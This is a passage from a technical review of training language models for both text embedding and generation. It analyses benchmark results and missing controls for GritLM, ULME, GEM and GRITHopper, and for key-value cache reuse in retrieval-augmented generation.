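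This contrasts with PromptEOL, where an example improved embeddings from frozen OPT models. PromptEOL takes its embedding from a hidden state used to predict the next word, so the model can use the example as it would in ordinary generation. GritLM's embedding is a mean over the text's tokens, and the instructions used to train the final model contained no examples. The ability to learn from examples in a prompt does not seem to carry over from generation to embedding, even though the weights are the same. The test used only one example per task, so it doesn't rule out success with other prompts or more training of this kind.

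### Preference tuning after joint training

Developers usually follow instruction training with preference tuning, which trains a model to write the kind of answers people prefer. Muennighoff and colleagues tuned both GritLM models with KTO, which uses responses labelled desirable or undesirable. This stage included no embedding training.

| Model | MTEB | Generation | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
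| GritLM 7B | 66.8 | 55.5 | 74.8 |
| GritLM 7B after KTO | 66.7 | 57.4 | 86.7 |
| GritLM 8x7B | 65.7 | 65.7 | 84.0 |
| GritLM 8x7B after KTO | 65.2 | 66.2 | 95.3 |

Embedding performance fell only slightly. The larger model's generation average rose a little, but its scores on some individual benchmarks changed much more. GSM8K rose from 61.5 to 79.5, while TyDi QA fell from 58.2 to 31.4.

Embedding-only training, by contrast, ruined Mistral's ability to write. This doesn't show that embeddings are more robust than writing, because the two cases aren't comparable. GritLM had already learned to keep its two modes apart, and preference tuning may have changed its weights much less than contrastive training changed Mistral's. Developers can therefore put a joint model through a later round of generative training and still have a good embedding model, although a search system might have to embed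 its documents again.

### From "state of the art" to "among the top models"

Muennighoff and colleagues posted the GRIT preprint in February 2024 and published a revised version at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025. The scores of the GritLM models are the same in both, but the claims about other models became more modest:

| Claim | Muennighoff and colleagues, preprint | Muennighoff and colleagues, ICLR version |
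|---|---|---|
| GritLM 7B on MTEB | "sets a new state of the art" among open models | "among the top models" |
| GritLM 7B on generation | Better than "all models up to its size" | Better than "various models up to its size" |
| GritLM 8x7B on generation | Better than all the open models they tried | "even stronger generative performance" than the 7B model |
| Joint model against its controls | "no performance loss" | "no performance loss" |

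Muennighoff and colleagues also removed a remark that they expected the method to work for any language model, including non-transformers. The abstract on their preprint page, which they last revised in March 2025, still has the 2024 wording.

The claim about the controls didn't need to change, because it doesn't depend on what other laboratories release.

Both versions also report that GritLM 7B beats the ten times larger Llama 2 70B on generation, by 55.5 to 46.4. But Llama 2 70B scores zero on AlpacaEval because it isn't a chat model. On the other five tasks, it averages 55.7 and GritLM 7B averages 51.6. Tülu 2 13B is a fairer comparison because it is a chat model, and GritLM 7B leads it by 55.5 to 52.4.

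### How GritLM's standing has changed

GritLM 7B led narrowly on embedding in early 2024, with an MTEB score of 66.8, 0.2 points above E5-Mistral. OpenAI's best embedding model at the time scored 64.6. BGE Large, an encoder with about a twentieth of GritLM's parameters, scored 64.2.

Embedding-only models soon overtook GritLM. The second version of NV-Embed, also built from Mistral 7B, reached 72.3 on the same benchmark. SFR-Embedding-2, another 7-billion-parameter model based on Mistral, averages 69.8 in *Let LLMs Speak Embedding Languages* (2025), which is higher than GritLM's score on either English version of MTEB. In the ICLR version, Muennighoff and colleagues name NV-Embed and Llama 3 among the stronger models that had appeared since the preprint, but note that none was strong at both tasks.

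By 2026, GritLM had become an older reference model. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* includes E5-Mistral and NV-Embed in its main tests, but not GritLM. Newer joint models also start from later backbones. *ULME* (2026), for example, uses Qwen3.

GritLM's embedding-only control had the same score and would have fallen just as far in the rankings, so GritLM's fall isn't evidence against joint training. Joint training helped with the weakest embedding data and made no difference with the best data that Muennighoff and colleagues had. But NV-Embed's training data and methods raised the score Mistral 7B could achieve on MTEB by more than 5 points, and we can't tell from the GRIT experiments whether a joint model would still match its controls at that level.

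## Joint training after GRIT: gains, losses and attempts to link the two tasks

GRIT's final joint model matched both of its controls, but that result comes from one backbone and one mix of data. Other teams have since trained models on both losses, and some found that the next-token loss made embeddings worse while others found that it improved them. Missing controls make several of these results hard to interpret.

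### A joint model with worse embeddings

The clearest loss comes from Cui, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Think Then Embed*. They wanted a model that writes some reasoning about a query before embedding it, so they trained Qwen2-VL 2B, which takes images as well as text, on both losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{joint}}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}}$$

The baseline was the same backbone trained on the contrastive loss alone. The table shows how often each model ranked the right candidate first on MMEB, a benchmark of 36 datasets with images and text.

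| Training | Classification | Questions about images | Retrieval | Finding objects | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive only | 57.6 | 47.5 | 65.0 | 71.6 | 58.9 |
| Joint, λ = 1 | 50.7 | 43.2 | 59.5 | 67.1 | 52.3 |
| Joint, λ = 10 | 51.4 | 45.8 | 59.2 | 68.6 | 54.7 |
| Joint, λ = 100 | 52.4 | 48.3 | 61.5 | 68.8 | 56.2 |

Adding the next-token loss lowers the score by 6.6 points when the two losses have equal weight and by 2.7 when the contrastive loss has 100 times the weight. (Some overall scores don't quite match the scores for their parts, but recomputing them gives the same ranking.) These drops count against the coexistence claim for this setup.

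### Three possible causes

Cui and colleagues suggest that the two losses may have conflicting gradients. A loss's gradient is the direction in which changing the weights raises that loss fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. In plain gradient descent with a small step size $\eta$, one joint step changes the contrastive loss by about

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}\approx-\eta\left(\lambda\lVert g_{\text{con}}\rVert^2+g_{\text{con}}\cdot g_{\text{gen}}\right)$$

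where $g_{\text{con}}$ and $g_{\text{gen}}$ are the two gradients. If they point in opposing directions, their dot product is negative and works against the contrastive loss. Suppose a model has only two weights, with $g_{\text{con}}=(1,0)$ and $g_{\text{gen}}=(-2,1)$. The dot product is −2. At λ = 1 the step raises the contrastive loss by $\eta$, and at λ = 10 it lowers it by $8\eta$.

Gradient conflict fits the partial recovery at higher values of λ, but so does almost any other harm from the next-token loss, because such harm would shrink as that loss's relative weight fell. Cui and colleagues did not measure the angle between the two gradients during training, which would test for conflict directly.

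They also suggest that the last layer may be the wrong place to take an embedding from, because next-token training specialises it for choosing tokens. Another of their experiments gives this some support. They froze a model they had trained to write reasoning, then trained only an embedding head on top of it. Simple heads that pooled the last layer's hidden states scored between 44.4 and 49.3. A head made from a trainable copy of the last eight layers, which took as input the hidden states from eight layers before the end, scored 68.8, compared with 68.7 for a separately fine-tuned embedding model.

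The backbone was frozen, so conflicting gradients from the two losses can't explain the low scores of the simple heads. However, the eight-layer head also had far more trainable weights than the simple heads. Putting an equally large head on the last layer would show how much the choice of layer matters.

Leakage is another possible cause. In *Reasoning Guided Embeddings*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on reasoning that a larger model had written after being given the correct target. Such reasoning can reveal the target, so the contrastive loss can fall without the model learning anything about the query. To check, they paired the correct reasoning and target with the wrong query, and the loss still fell.

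On MMEB, their model scored 60.4 when trained on embeddings taken after the supplied reasoning, while a model that embedded queries directly scored 63.7. When their model wrote its own reasoning during contrastive training, it scored 67.4. Cui and colleagues' joint model also took its embedding from the end of the reasoning text, so leakage may have lowered its scores too.

Liu and colleagues then varied the weights of the two losses:

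| Next-token weight : contrastive weight | MMEB |
|---|---|
| 100 : 1 | 53.1 |
| 10 : 1 | 62.7 |
| 1 : 1 | 66.2 |
| 1 : 10 | 67.4 |
| 1 : 100 | 67.2 |
| No next-token loss | 63.7 |

A next-token loss makes the embeddings much worse when it dominates training, but a small one seems to improve them. Adding one with only a hundredth of the contrastive loss's weight raises the score by 3.5 points, which suggests that something else is responsible for much of the gain. The model trained without this loss appears to embed queries directly, while the others write reasoning first. With reasoning switched off at test time, the best model still scores 65.7, so about 2 points of the gain remain. Those could come from the next-token loss, from contrastive training on the reasoning, or from both.

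Joint training can produce good embeddings in multimodal models. *CAFe* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports state-of-the-art results on both retrieval and generation after training vision-language models on the two losses. But beating other models is weaker evidence that the two tasks can coexist than matching single-task controls, as GRIT did.

### A gain in multi-step search

*GRITHopper* (Erker, Reimers and Gurevych, 2025) gives better evidence that generation can help embedding, by comparing a text model with an embedding-only control. The model, also called GRITHopper, is GritLM 7B fine-tuned for questions that need several passages. To find out where a film's director was born, for example, a system may need one passage that names the director and another that gives the birthplace. GRITHopper embeds the question, finds a passage, adds it to the question, and embeds the longer text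 to find the next one.

Unlike GRIT, GRITHopper can apply both losses to the same text. The contrastive loss trains the model to find the next passage, while the next-token loss trains it to predict the text of the question and passages. The table gives results on MuSiQue, where the model had to pick each passage from a set with about 20 distractors. The search continued only while the model's top choice was right.

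| Training | Right passage ranked first, % |
|---|---|
| Contrastive loss only | 78.0 |
| Both losses on the same text | 80.8 |
| Both, with final answers added to the next-token data | 82.1 |
| Both, with answers and labelled irrelevant passages added | 82.3 |

The increase from 78.0 to 80.8 is the most informative, because the joint model was trained on no extra text. It supports the reinforcement claim in a narrow setting. But the starting model, GritLM, had already been trained on both losses. Fine-tuning it on the contrastive loss alone may have damaged abilities that the next-token loss preserved, which could also explain the increase. The same may have happened with GRIT's weaker embedding data.

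Erker and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with five training datasets, two random seeds and searches over whole collections. Adding the answers raised scores by 0.7 to 2.9 points on four of five test sets. These runs had no contrastive-only model, so they confirm that adding the answers helps, but not that the basic next-token loss does.

GRITHopper is less encouraging about whether one model can do both tasks well. In the larger runs, generative performance took about three times as much training to peak as embedding performance did. Erker and colleagues kept the version with the best embeddings, which scored 59.0 when it reranked passages by generating judgements of their relevance. Further training raised that score to as much as 76.8 but made the embeddings overfit. The researchers also don't expect the model to write well on other tasks, because its training included no general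 instructions.

### GEM: forcing a text through one token

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GEM*, set out to add embeddings to an existing generator with much less data and no labels. (A different model with the same name, *GEM* (2026), also trains on both losses.) Their method works as follows:

1. Insert a special token into about 20% of the training texts. The text after it may be the rest of the passage or a copy of what came before.
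2. Change the attention mask so that tokens after the special token can't attend to anything before it. They can use only the special token and one another.
3. Train the model to predict the next token as usual. To predict the later text well, it has to compress the earlier text into the special token's hidden states.
4. Apply a contrastive loss, using the same text with some tokens randomly removed as the matching text.

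The software embeds a text by adding the special token at the end and taking that token's final hidden state. It leaves the token out when generating text. Both modes use causal attention. The 8-billion-parameter version could reconstruct texts of up to about 30 tokens from the special token alone.

The table shows retrieval scores on MTEB and scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, before and after this training.

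| Backbone | Retrieval: before | Retrieval: after | MMLU: before | MMLU: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4.4 | 30.1 | 31.7 | 28.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8.2 | 38.1 | 58.0 | 54.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 10.6 | 26.5 | 44.4 | 36.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.9 | 34.1 | 66.7 | 57.2 |

The two larger models lose 8 to 9 points on MMLU, though Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as "minimal". Random guessing scores 25, so Mistral loses about two-fifths of its margin above chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Llama 3 8B may need different settings. Its retrieval score is also below the 39.2 that LLM2Vec achieved with the same backbone, and LLM2Vec's adapters can be switched off to recover the original generator. MMLU doesn't test open-ended writing, so the full loss in generation ability could be larger or smaller.

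GEM is only partly an example of joint training. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}$$

with $\alpha$ set to 0 for the first 100 steps and then raised quickly to 1. A run of 32,000 texts in batches of 32 has 1,000 steps, so the next-token loss had little or no weight for most of the training.

The first phase still shows that a next-token loss can improve embeddings when the model has to use them to make its predictions. With Llama 3.2 1B, this phase alone raised the average on 15 MTEB tasks from 18.3 to 48.1, and the contrastive loss then raised it to 54.4. The low starting score probably exaggerates the gain, since Zhang and colleagues' scores for unmodified Llama 3 8B and Mistral are well below those in earlier papers. Without a result for the contrastive loss alone, we can't tell whether the first phase improves the final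 embeddings or whether the contrastive loss would have reached the same score without it.

The drop in MMLU also came before the contrastive loss was introduced. The 1B model's score fell from 31.7 to 27.7 in the next-token phase and was 28.4 after both phases. These scores are too close to chance to be strong evidence about larger models, but they are a reason not to blame every loss of generative ability on contrastive training.

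### ULME: using the answer to train the embedding

*ULME*, from Tencent and Sichuan University, tries to link the two tasks more directly. It argues that in GritLM and GEM the two abilities share weights but have little influence on each other. ULME uses the hidden states of an answer to help train the representation of the query.

A training input consists of a query, four slots and an answer, in that order. The slots are extra tokens whose input vectors the model learns. Attention is causal throughout, so the slots can draw on the query but not on the answer, while the answer can draw on both. The model trains on three losses:

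- **Contrastive loss.** The first slot's final hidden state serves as the query's embedding. This loss pulls it towards the embedding of a matching document, which comes from a slot placed after the document.
- **Next-token loss.** This trains the model to write the answer. It also affects the slots, because the answer's tokens attend to them.
- **Predictive loss.** This pulls the last slot's hidden state towards the average of the answer's hidden states, and away from the averages for other answers in the batch.

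If $s_i$ is the last slot's state for query $i$ and $r_i$ is the average for its answer, the predictive loss for that query is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}=-\log\frac{\exp(s_i\cdot\text{sg}(r_i)/T)}{\sum_k\exp(s_i\cdot\text{sg}(r_k)/T)}$$

The total loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}}+0.3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$.

Here sg stands for stop-gradient, which leaves a value unchanged but makes training treat it as a constant. For example, if the loss were $(s-r)^2$, with $s=0$ and $r=1$ at the start, ordinary training would move both numbers until they met at 0.5. With a stop-gradient on $r$, only $s$ moves, and it ends at 1. In ULME, the slot similarly moves towards the answer, and the stop-gradient helps prevent training from lowering the predictive loss by making the answers' hidden states easier to match. The protection is incomplete because the slot and the answer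 use the same weights, so an update that changes the slot's state can still change the answer's.

At test time the model can embed a query without generating any text, since the slots come before the answer. The MTEB embedding is the first slot's state, but the predictive loss acts on the last slot's state. The answer is therefore linked to the tested embedding indirectly, through shared weights and the last slot's attention to the first.

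### ULME's results with Qwen3 8B

The next table compares ULME with two other methods on version 2 of the English MTEB, all using Qwen3 8B.

| Method | Retrieval | Similarity | Clustering | Classification | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM2Vec | 42.7 | 72.6 | 40.6 | 72.5 | 56.8 |
| LLM2VEC-GEN | 43.4 | 79.7 | 49.8 | 77.6 | 61.9 |
| ULME | 52.3 | 82.2 | 50.0 | 77.1 | 66.0 |

*ULME* attributes these gaps to the training objective because the models share a backbone, but their training data also differ. ULME was trained on labelled pairs from the E5 data. LLM2Vec used no labelled pairs, and BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues describe LLM2VEC-GEN as self-supervised.

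Labelled pairs alone can make a difference of this size. Adding them to LLM2Vec's training raised Mistral 7B's score on the original MTEB by 8 points, which is close to ULME's 9.2-point lead over LLM2Vec, though the backbone and benchmark version are different. Among the four task types in the table, ULME's lead over LLM2VEC-GEN is largest on retrieval, where labelled queries and documents should help most.

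E5-Mistral and GritLM 7B, which were trained on similar data, score 67.0 and 66.4 on the same version of MTEB, both slightly above ULME despite their older backbone. Good labelled data is therefore enough to explain ULME's average score.

The full results list LLM2Vec baseline scores for Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B that agree to within 0.01 points in all seven task types. Two different backbones are unlikely to produce such similar scores, so one set is probably a copying error.

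For generation, ULME's developers did train a control on the next-token loss alone:

| Test | Original Qwen3 8B | Generation-only | ULME |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 74.8 | 75.1 | 75.1 |
| GSM8K | 91.2 | 78.6 | 89.5 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU | 61.8 | 60.2 | 61.9 |
| HumanEval | 71.3 | 67.7 | 72.6 |

ULME beats this control by 10.8 points on GSM8K, but only because the control lost 12.6 points in training. ULME scores about the same as the original model, which suggests that embedding and generation can coexist in one model but isn't an improvement in generation.

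The listed settings also put the control at a disadvantage, giving it one generation example per GPU at each step and ULME eight. Over 3,000 steps on eight GPUs, the control trains on 24,000 generation examples and ULME on 192,000. Smaller batches give noisier updates, which could explain some of the control's losses. ULME's advantage also isn't consistent across model sizes. With Qwen3 0.6B, ULME scores 45.4 on GSM8K, below the control's 49.6.

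These benchmarks don't detect all of the losses. ULME's developers noticed that the model had become somewhat worse at multi-turn conversations, strict output formats and some kinds of instruction-following. They attribute this to the narrow generation data, which consisted mostly of reasoning problems, and expect broader data to restore these abilities, but they have not tested this.

### Do the slots and losses help each other?

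The experiments on ULME's individual parts used Qwen2.5 7B and ten MTEB tasks. The first varied the number of slots. With no slots, the embedding is the last query token's hidden state, which the model also has to use to predict the first token of the answer.

| Slots | Embedding | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.6 | 74.5 | 87.8 |
| 1 | 62.4 | 76.1 | 89.4 |
| 2 | 63.1 | 76.4 | 89.8 |
| 4 | 63.8 | 76.5 | 90.0 |
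| 8 | 63.6 | 76.3 | 89.9 |

Four slots add 5.2 points, and the first slot alone adds 3.8 of them. That gain fits the argument that one hidden state can't easily serve both as an embedding and as a next-token predictor. But a dedicated token might also help a model trained only on embedding, in which case the gain would be weak evidence of conflict between the tasks. A second slot, which lets the contrastive and predictive losses use separate ones, adds only 0.7 points.

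Small differences in these experiments should be read with caution. The default model scores 76.5 on MMLU here but 74.3 in the full results, in what should be the same setup. That 2.2-point gap is as large as the MMLU gain from adding slots.

The developers also removed each loss in turn:

| Losses used | Embedding | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 63.8 | 76.5 | 90.0 |
| Contrastive and next-token | 60.2 | 76.4 | 89.9 |
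| Contrastive and predictive | 61.0 | 61.8 | 74.2 |
| Next-token and predictive | 31.2 | 76.6 | 90.1 |

Each loss raises the embedding score when the other two are present. Removing the predictive loss lowers the score by 3.6 points, and removing the next-token loss lowers it by 2.8. The ULME paper concludes that the losses supervise one shared representation, rather than three tasks that merely share weights.

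The table has no model trained on the contrastive loss alone, so it can't show how an ordinary next-token loss affects embedding. If such a model scored $C$, adding only the next-token loss would change the score by $60.2-C$. If $C$ is 58, the next-token loss helps by 2.2 points. If $C$ is 62, it hurts by 1.8 points, and the predictive loss more than offsets this. If $C$ is 60.2, the next-token loss has no effect on embedding by itself, as in GRIT's final comparison.

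The 2.8-point drop doesn't settle the question either. Without next-token training, the model's MMLU score falls by nearly 15 points, so its answer states may become poor targets for the predictive loss. The next-token loss could then matter only because it keeps those targets useful.

The predictive loss may help because it adds contrastive training data. It is a contrastive loss that matches questions with answers, and the answers come from OpenThoughts-114k, a separate dataset from the one used for the main contrastive loss. The extra pairs could produce a gain even if the model never learned to write the answers.

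### The controls that would settle it

A fair test would train every version from the same backbone, with the same slots, data, batch sizes and number of steps, and repeat each run with several random seeds. ULME's developers would need to add four models to the ones they have:

- **Contrastive loss only, with slots.** Comparing this with the contrastive and next-token model would show whether ordinary generative training helps or harms the embeddings.
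- **Contrastive loss only, without slots.** This would show whether a dedicated token helps even when no next-token loss competes for the hidden state.
- **Contrastive loss only, with the OpenThoughts questions and answers as extra pairs.** The model would embed each answer as a separate document. If this matched the full ULME model, the extra pairs would explain the gain, and the answer's generative hidden states would have no special value.
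- **Next-token loss only, with eight examples per GPU.** This would give the generation comparison a control that had seen as many answers as ULME.

Measuring the angle between the gradients of the contrastive and next-token losses during the joint runs would also test Cui and colleagues' explanation. If the gradients rarely opposed each other but the joint model still produced worse embeddings than the contrastive-only model, gradient conflict would be an unlikely cause.

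## Reusing one model's computation for search and answering

GritLM uses one set of weights for embedding and generation, but it normally processes a question twice, once to embed it and once to answer it, and reuses nothing between the two passes. If the two tasks were one in a stronger sense than sharing weights, the states a model computes to embed a text should also help it answer from that text.

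Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a good test because it needs both embedding and generation for the same texts. A RAG system embeds a question, finds a document with a similar embedding, and gives both texts to a generator, which writes the answer. With separate models for embedding and generation, the question and the document each go through both models, for a total of four passes.

When a language model processes a text, it computes attention keys and values for every token at every layer. Later tokens need nothing else from earlier ones, so generators store these keys and values in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them for every new token. *InfoFlow KV* (2026) notes that when answers are short, computing the cache for the prompt is often most of the work. A model that has already embedded a text could skip that work if it could use the keys and values from the embedding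 pass to generate an answer.

### GRIT's caching experiment

Muennighoff and colleagues tested this reuse with GritLM 7B on Natural Questions, searching 2.7 million passages. They counted a response as correct if it contained an accepted answer anywhere. They measured speed separately, generating 16 tokens from a 4,000-token document with a 1-token question, and 16 from a 1-token document with a 4,000-token question.

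| States reused | First in the prompt | Correct, % | CPU seconds, long document | CPU seconds, long question | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | – | 21.0 | 4.3 | 13.7 | – |
| None | Question | 30.5 | 11.6 | 14.9 | 43 GB |
| Question's | Question | 25.5 | 18.3 | 6.9 | 43 GB |
| None | Document | 30.5 | 14.2 | 15.3 | 43 GB |
| Document's | Document | 33.4 | 5.3 | 23.2 | 30 TB |
| Both | Question | 21.6 | 5.1 | 6.6 | 30 TB |
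| Both | Document | 18.4 | 5.2 | 6.4 | 30 TB |

Retrieval adds 9.5 points, but reusing the question's states loses about half of that gain. Reusing both the question's and the document's states loses nearly all of it, or makes the model score lower than it does with no document.

Reusing a model's computation doesn't have to make its answers worse. Under causal attention, the text that comes first in a prompt attends only to itself, so its keys and values are the same whatever follows. But GritLM embeds with bidirectional attention, so its cached keys and values for early tokens already reflect later tokens, which never happens when it generates. GritLM also uses a different prompt format for embedding than for generation. Using the embedding format in ordinary RAG lowered the score from 30.5 to 29.4, so the format explains about 1 point of the 5-point loss. Muennighoff and colleagues attribute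 most of the rest to the difference in attention.

Reusing both caches creates another mismatch, because the model has processed each text without the other, whereas in an ordinary prompt the second text attends to the first. Muennighoff and colleagues expect fine-tuning GritLM on RAG to fix these problems, but they did not try it.

Reusing the document's states raised the score, even though those states have the same attention mismatch. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that a document needs less thorough understanding than a question, so slightly corrupted states do no harm. That would explain an unchanged score better than a gain of 2.9 points. Bidirectional states may represent a passage better, or they may have led to longer responses, which are more likely to contain an accepted answer.

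### What the 60% speed-up requires

The GRIT abstract reports that the unified model speeds up RAG by more than 60% for long documents. This figure comes from a CPU test in which reusing the document's states cut the time from 14.2 to 5.3 seconds, or 63%. On a GPU the saving was 31%, and with only 250 cached tokens it was negligible. Reusing the states of the shorter text made the system slower. Muennighoff and colleagues describe the speed in those cases as about the same, but the CPU times in their table rise by more than half.

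The accuracy result comes from much shorter documents than the speed result. The cache takes about 12.5 MB per passage, and Mistral 7B's keys and values take 131,072 bytes per token at the precision used, so the passages average about 95 tokens. A 4,000-token document would need about half a gigabyte. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a system can save 60% of the time and keep its accuracy on the same documents.

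This speed-up also doesn't require a unified model. Muennighoff and colleagues point out that any generator can store document caches, though this takes one extra pass per document when building the index. *TurboRAG* (2024) does this with ordinary RAG and reports that the first token of the answer arrives 8.6 times sooner on average, with comparable accuracy. However, *MemLLM* (2026) finds that loading gigabytes of caches from storage severely limits RAG on personal devices. A unified model is needed only to reuse the question's states, and in GritLM that reuse lowers accuracy.

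### Searching in the middle of a causal pass

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *OneGen*, avoid the attention mismatch by keeping causal attention for both tasks. Their method, also called OneGen, works as follows:

1. The model embeds each document in advance, using the hidden state of a special token at its end.
2. While generating text, the model produces a search token whenever it needs a document. The hidden state of this token is the query embedding.
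3. The software adds the text of the best match to the context, and the model continues.

For example, when asked whether Alan Turing and Newton came from the same country, the model writes a question about Turing's country, searches, writes the answer, and then does the same for Newton. Training applies a loss to the special tokens that compares one matching document with one non-matching document, and applies the next-token loss to the rest of the output.

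The team added OneGen to Self-RAG, an existing question-answering method, in place of its separate retriever, Contriever. The average score on four datasets rose from 64.3 to 65.8. On questions that need several documents, Llama 2 7B with OneGen beat the same generator with Contriever on both answers and search:

| Dataset | Answer score: Contriever | Answer score: OneGen | Right document first, %: Contriever | Right document first, %: OneGen |
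|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 65.6 | 67.9 | 73.8 | 75.9 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 74.4 | 78.9 | 68.8 | 69.8 |

These gains don't show that sharing a pass helps search. Contriever is a much smaller model, and in the comparison on these two datasets the team trained only the generator, while OneGen's training also covered search. A fairer comparison, for generation, used the same training data for both models. On finding names in a text, OneGen scored 71.5 and a model with ordinary fine-tuning scored 71.1, so the search tokens didn't hurt performance on that narrow task.

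OneGen saves less time than document caching because it avoids only the second pass over the query. The generator still has to process each retrieved document as text. In RAG, OneGen was 4% to 20% faster than the alternatives, with the largest savings for long queries.

*ImpRAG* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides a better control for search. Its model takes the query embedding from the eighth layer of Llama, retrieves passages, and continues the same pass through the remaining layers. One baseline instead used a separate copy of the first eight layers as its retriever. On four question-answering datasets, the shared model based on Llama 3.1 8B scored only 0.3 to 0.6 points higher than this baseline. It led by 3 to 12 points on tasks such as matching a name to its Wikipedia page, where the baseline searched with the whole prompt. But when a smaller version of the baseline was given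 hand-written queries for these tasks, it averaged 69.4, compared with 65.8 for the shared model of the same size. The shared pass therefore helped mainly by forming a suitable query from the prompt.

Even a generator with no embedding training computes much of what a search needs. In *One Model Is Enough*, Jiang (2026) had Qwen3-8B write search queries for conversations, then trained a 25-million-parameter network to turn the hidden states from that writing into query embeddings. The system found a relevant document in its top ten results 60.7% of the time, compared with 63.7% when a separate 8-billion-parameter model embedded the written query. The embedding step took 2 milliseconds instead of 43.5. The separate model still produced the document embeddings, so only the query's computation was shared.

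### One stored representation for search and answering

Sharing the document's computation is harder because its key-value cache is large. Some systems instead compress each document into a few vectors that the generator takes as input in place of the text. xRAG, an early example, uses a fixed search embedding. *One Token per Multimodal Evidence* (2026) argues that such embeddings can lack details that matter for an answer but not for search. *CLaRa* (2025) shares compressed vectors between reranking and answering.

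*A Unified Model and Document Representation for On-Device Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Killingback, Zamani and colleagues, April 2026) extended this to searching a whole collection. Its model, ECG (for "embed, compress, generate"), turns a passage of about 100 words into 16 or 32 vectors. For search, the software compares these vectors with the question's vectors, much as ColBERT does. For answering, a small network converts the same stored vectors into inputs for the generator.

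Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns to reconstruct half of a passage from its vectors or to predict the other half, with a contrastive loss on the same vectors. In the second, it learns to search and to imitate the answers of a generator that has the full text.

The table compares ECG with a system that searches with ColBERT and gives the generator the text. Scores are percentages of exactly correct answers, and "context" is the number of tokens or vectors used for documents.

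| Generator | System | Natural Questions | Context | TriviaQA | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | No search | 6.9 | 0 | 11.0 | 0 |
| SmolLM2 135M | ColBERT and text | 32.8 | 256 | 52.0 | 160 |
| SmolLM2 135M | ECG | 34.3 | 32 | 51.5 | 32 |
| Gemma 3 1B | No search | 14.2 | 0 | 26.7 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | ColBERT and text | 36.1 | 224 | 54.5 | 128 |
| Gemma 3 1B | ECG | 36.1 | 16 | 54.0 | 16 |

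ECG matches the text-based system with a fifth to a fourteenth of the context. Its vectors for 10,000 passages take up 0.74 GB, as much as ColBERT's alone and half as much as separate vectors for search and answering. An index with one vector per passage would need only 0.03 GB.

Compression reduces accuracy somewhat, but better search masks the loss. When Killingback and colleagues gave both generators the same search results, ECG generally did slightly worse than the generator given the full text. ECG's search was better than ColBERT's, perhaps because ECG was trained on questions from these two datasets, while ColBERT was trained on MS MARCO. They also tested on reduced collections of Wikipedia passages instead of the personal files the system is meant for.

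One control supports the reinforcement claim. It was a compression model with the same architecture as ECG but trained without the search losses. When both models were given the same top passage from ColBERT, ECG answered 29.7% of Natural Questions correctly, compared with 22.4% for the control. On TriviaQA, ECG scored 48.5% and the control 38.6%. Learning to search thus seems to have made the vectors more useful for answering, though ECG was also trained on a larger model's relevance scores and the control was not. ECG's accuracy also depends heavily on how the losses are balanced. Without learned scaling of the search losses, its score on Natural Questions fell from 34.3% to 17.3%.

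Hoffer, Blau and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval from Within*, use the same document states for search and answering, without compressing them for the generator. Their model is T5Gemma 2, whose encoder processes documents and whose decoder attends to the encoder's states while writing answers. They first trained the decoder to answer questions, then froze it and trained only about 164,000 parameters that turn its attention queries into search queries. This system answered an average of 42.2% of questions correctly over four datasets, compared with 39.2% when the same generator relied on search with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 embedding model and a reranker. On Natural Questions alone, it scored slightly lower, at 53.7% against 55.1%.

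The next table gives approximate storage for a passage of about 100 tokens, calculated from the published settings.

| Stored data | Use | Numbers stored at | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GritLM embedding | Search | 32 bits | 16 KB |
| ECG vectors | Search and answering | 32 bits | 74 KB |
| T5Gemma 2 encoder states | Search and answering | 8 bits | 250 KB |
| GritLM key-value cache | Answering | 16 bits | 12.5 MB |

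### Does causal attention remove the mismatch?

A model can reuse its computation on the question. OneGen takes the embedding from a token that follows the query. Under causal attention, that token can't change the query's states, so the generator can continue from exactly those states. *ULME* likewise reads the query's embedding and the next-token predictions from one causal pass. Causal attention alone would not make exact reuse possible in GritLM, because its embed tag comes before the text and affects every state after it.

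Causal attention may make the embeddings slightly worse. It did in GRIT's early experiments, but ImpRAG found no benefit from bidirectional attention.

Causal attention solves only part of the problem for documents. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) explains that reuse is exact when the stored text attends to nothing else, in training as well as in use. A document at the start of a prompt meets this condition, but a question or second document placed after it can't reuse states computed without the first document. According to *SIFT* (2026), reusing separately computed document caches significantly lowers accuracy, and existing systems limit the loss by recomputing some of the tokens, about 20% in one case.

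Causal attention isn't always necessary either. T5Gemma 2's encoder is bidirectional, but its states work for both search and answering because the decoder was trained to use them. GritLM's generator wasn't trained to use bidirectional states. Muennighoff and colleagues also trained causal versions of GritLM but report no caching results for them, so we don't know how much of the 5-point loss would remain without the attention mismatch.

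## Embedding the answer or reasoning a model would produce

A model that can generate text can first write an answer to a query, or some reasoning about what the user wants, and embed that along with the query. If this gives better embeddings than the query alone, it supports the reinforcement claim.

### HyDE: writing a hypothetical answer

A question may share few words with the passage that answers it, while two passages that answer the same question tend to be alike. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels*, used this fact in a search method called HyDE, for "hypothetical document embeddings". It requires no training:

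1. A generator, InstructGPT in the main experiments, writes several passages that answer the question.
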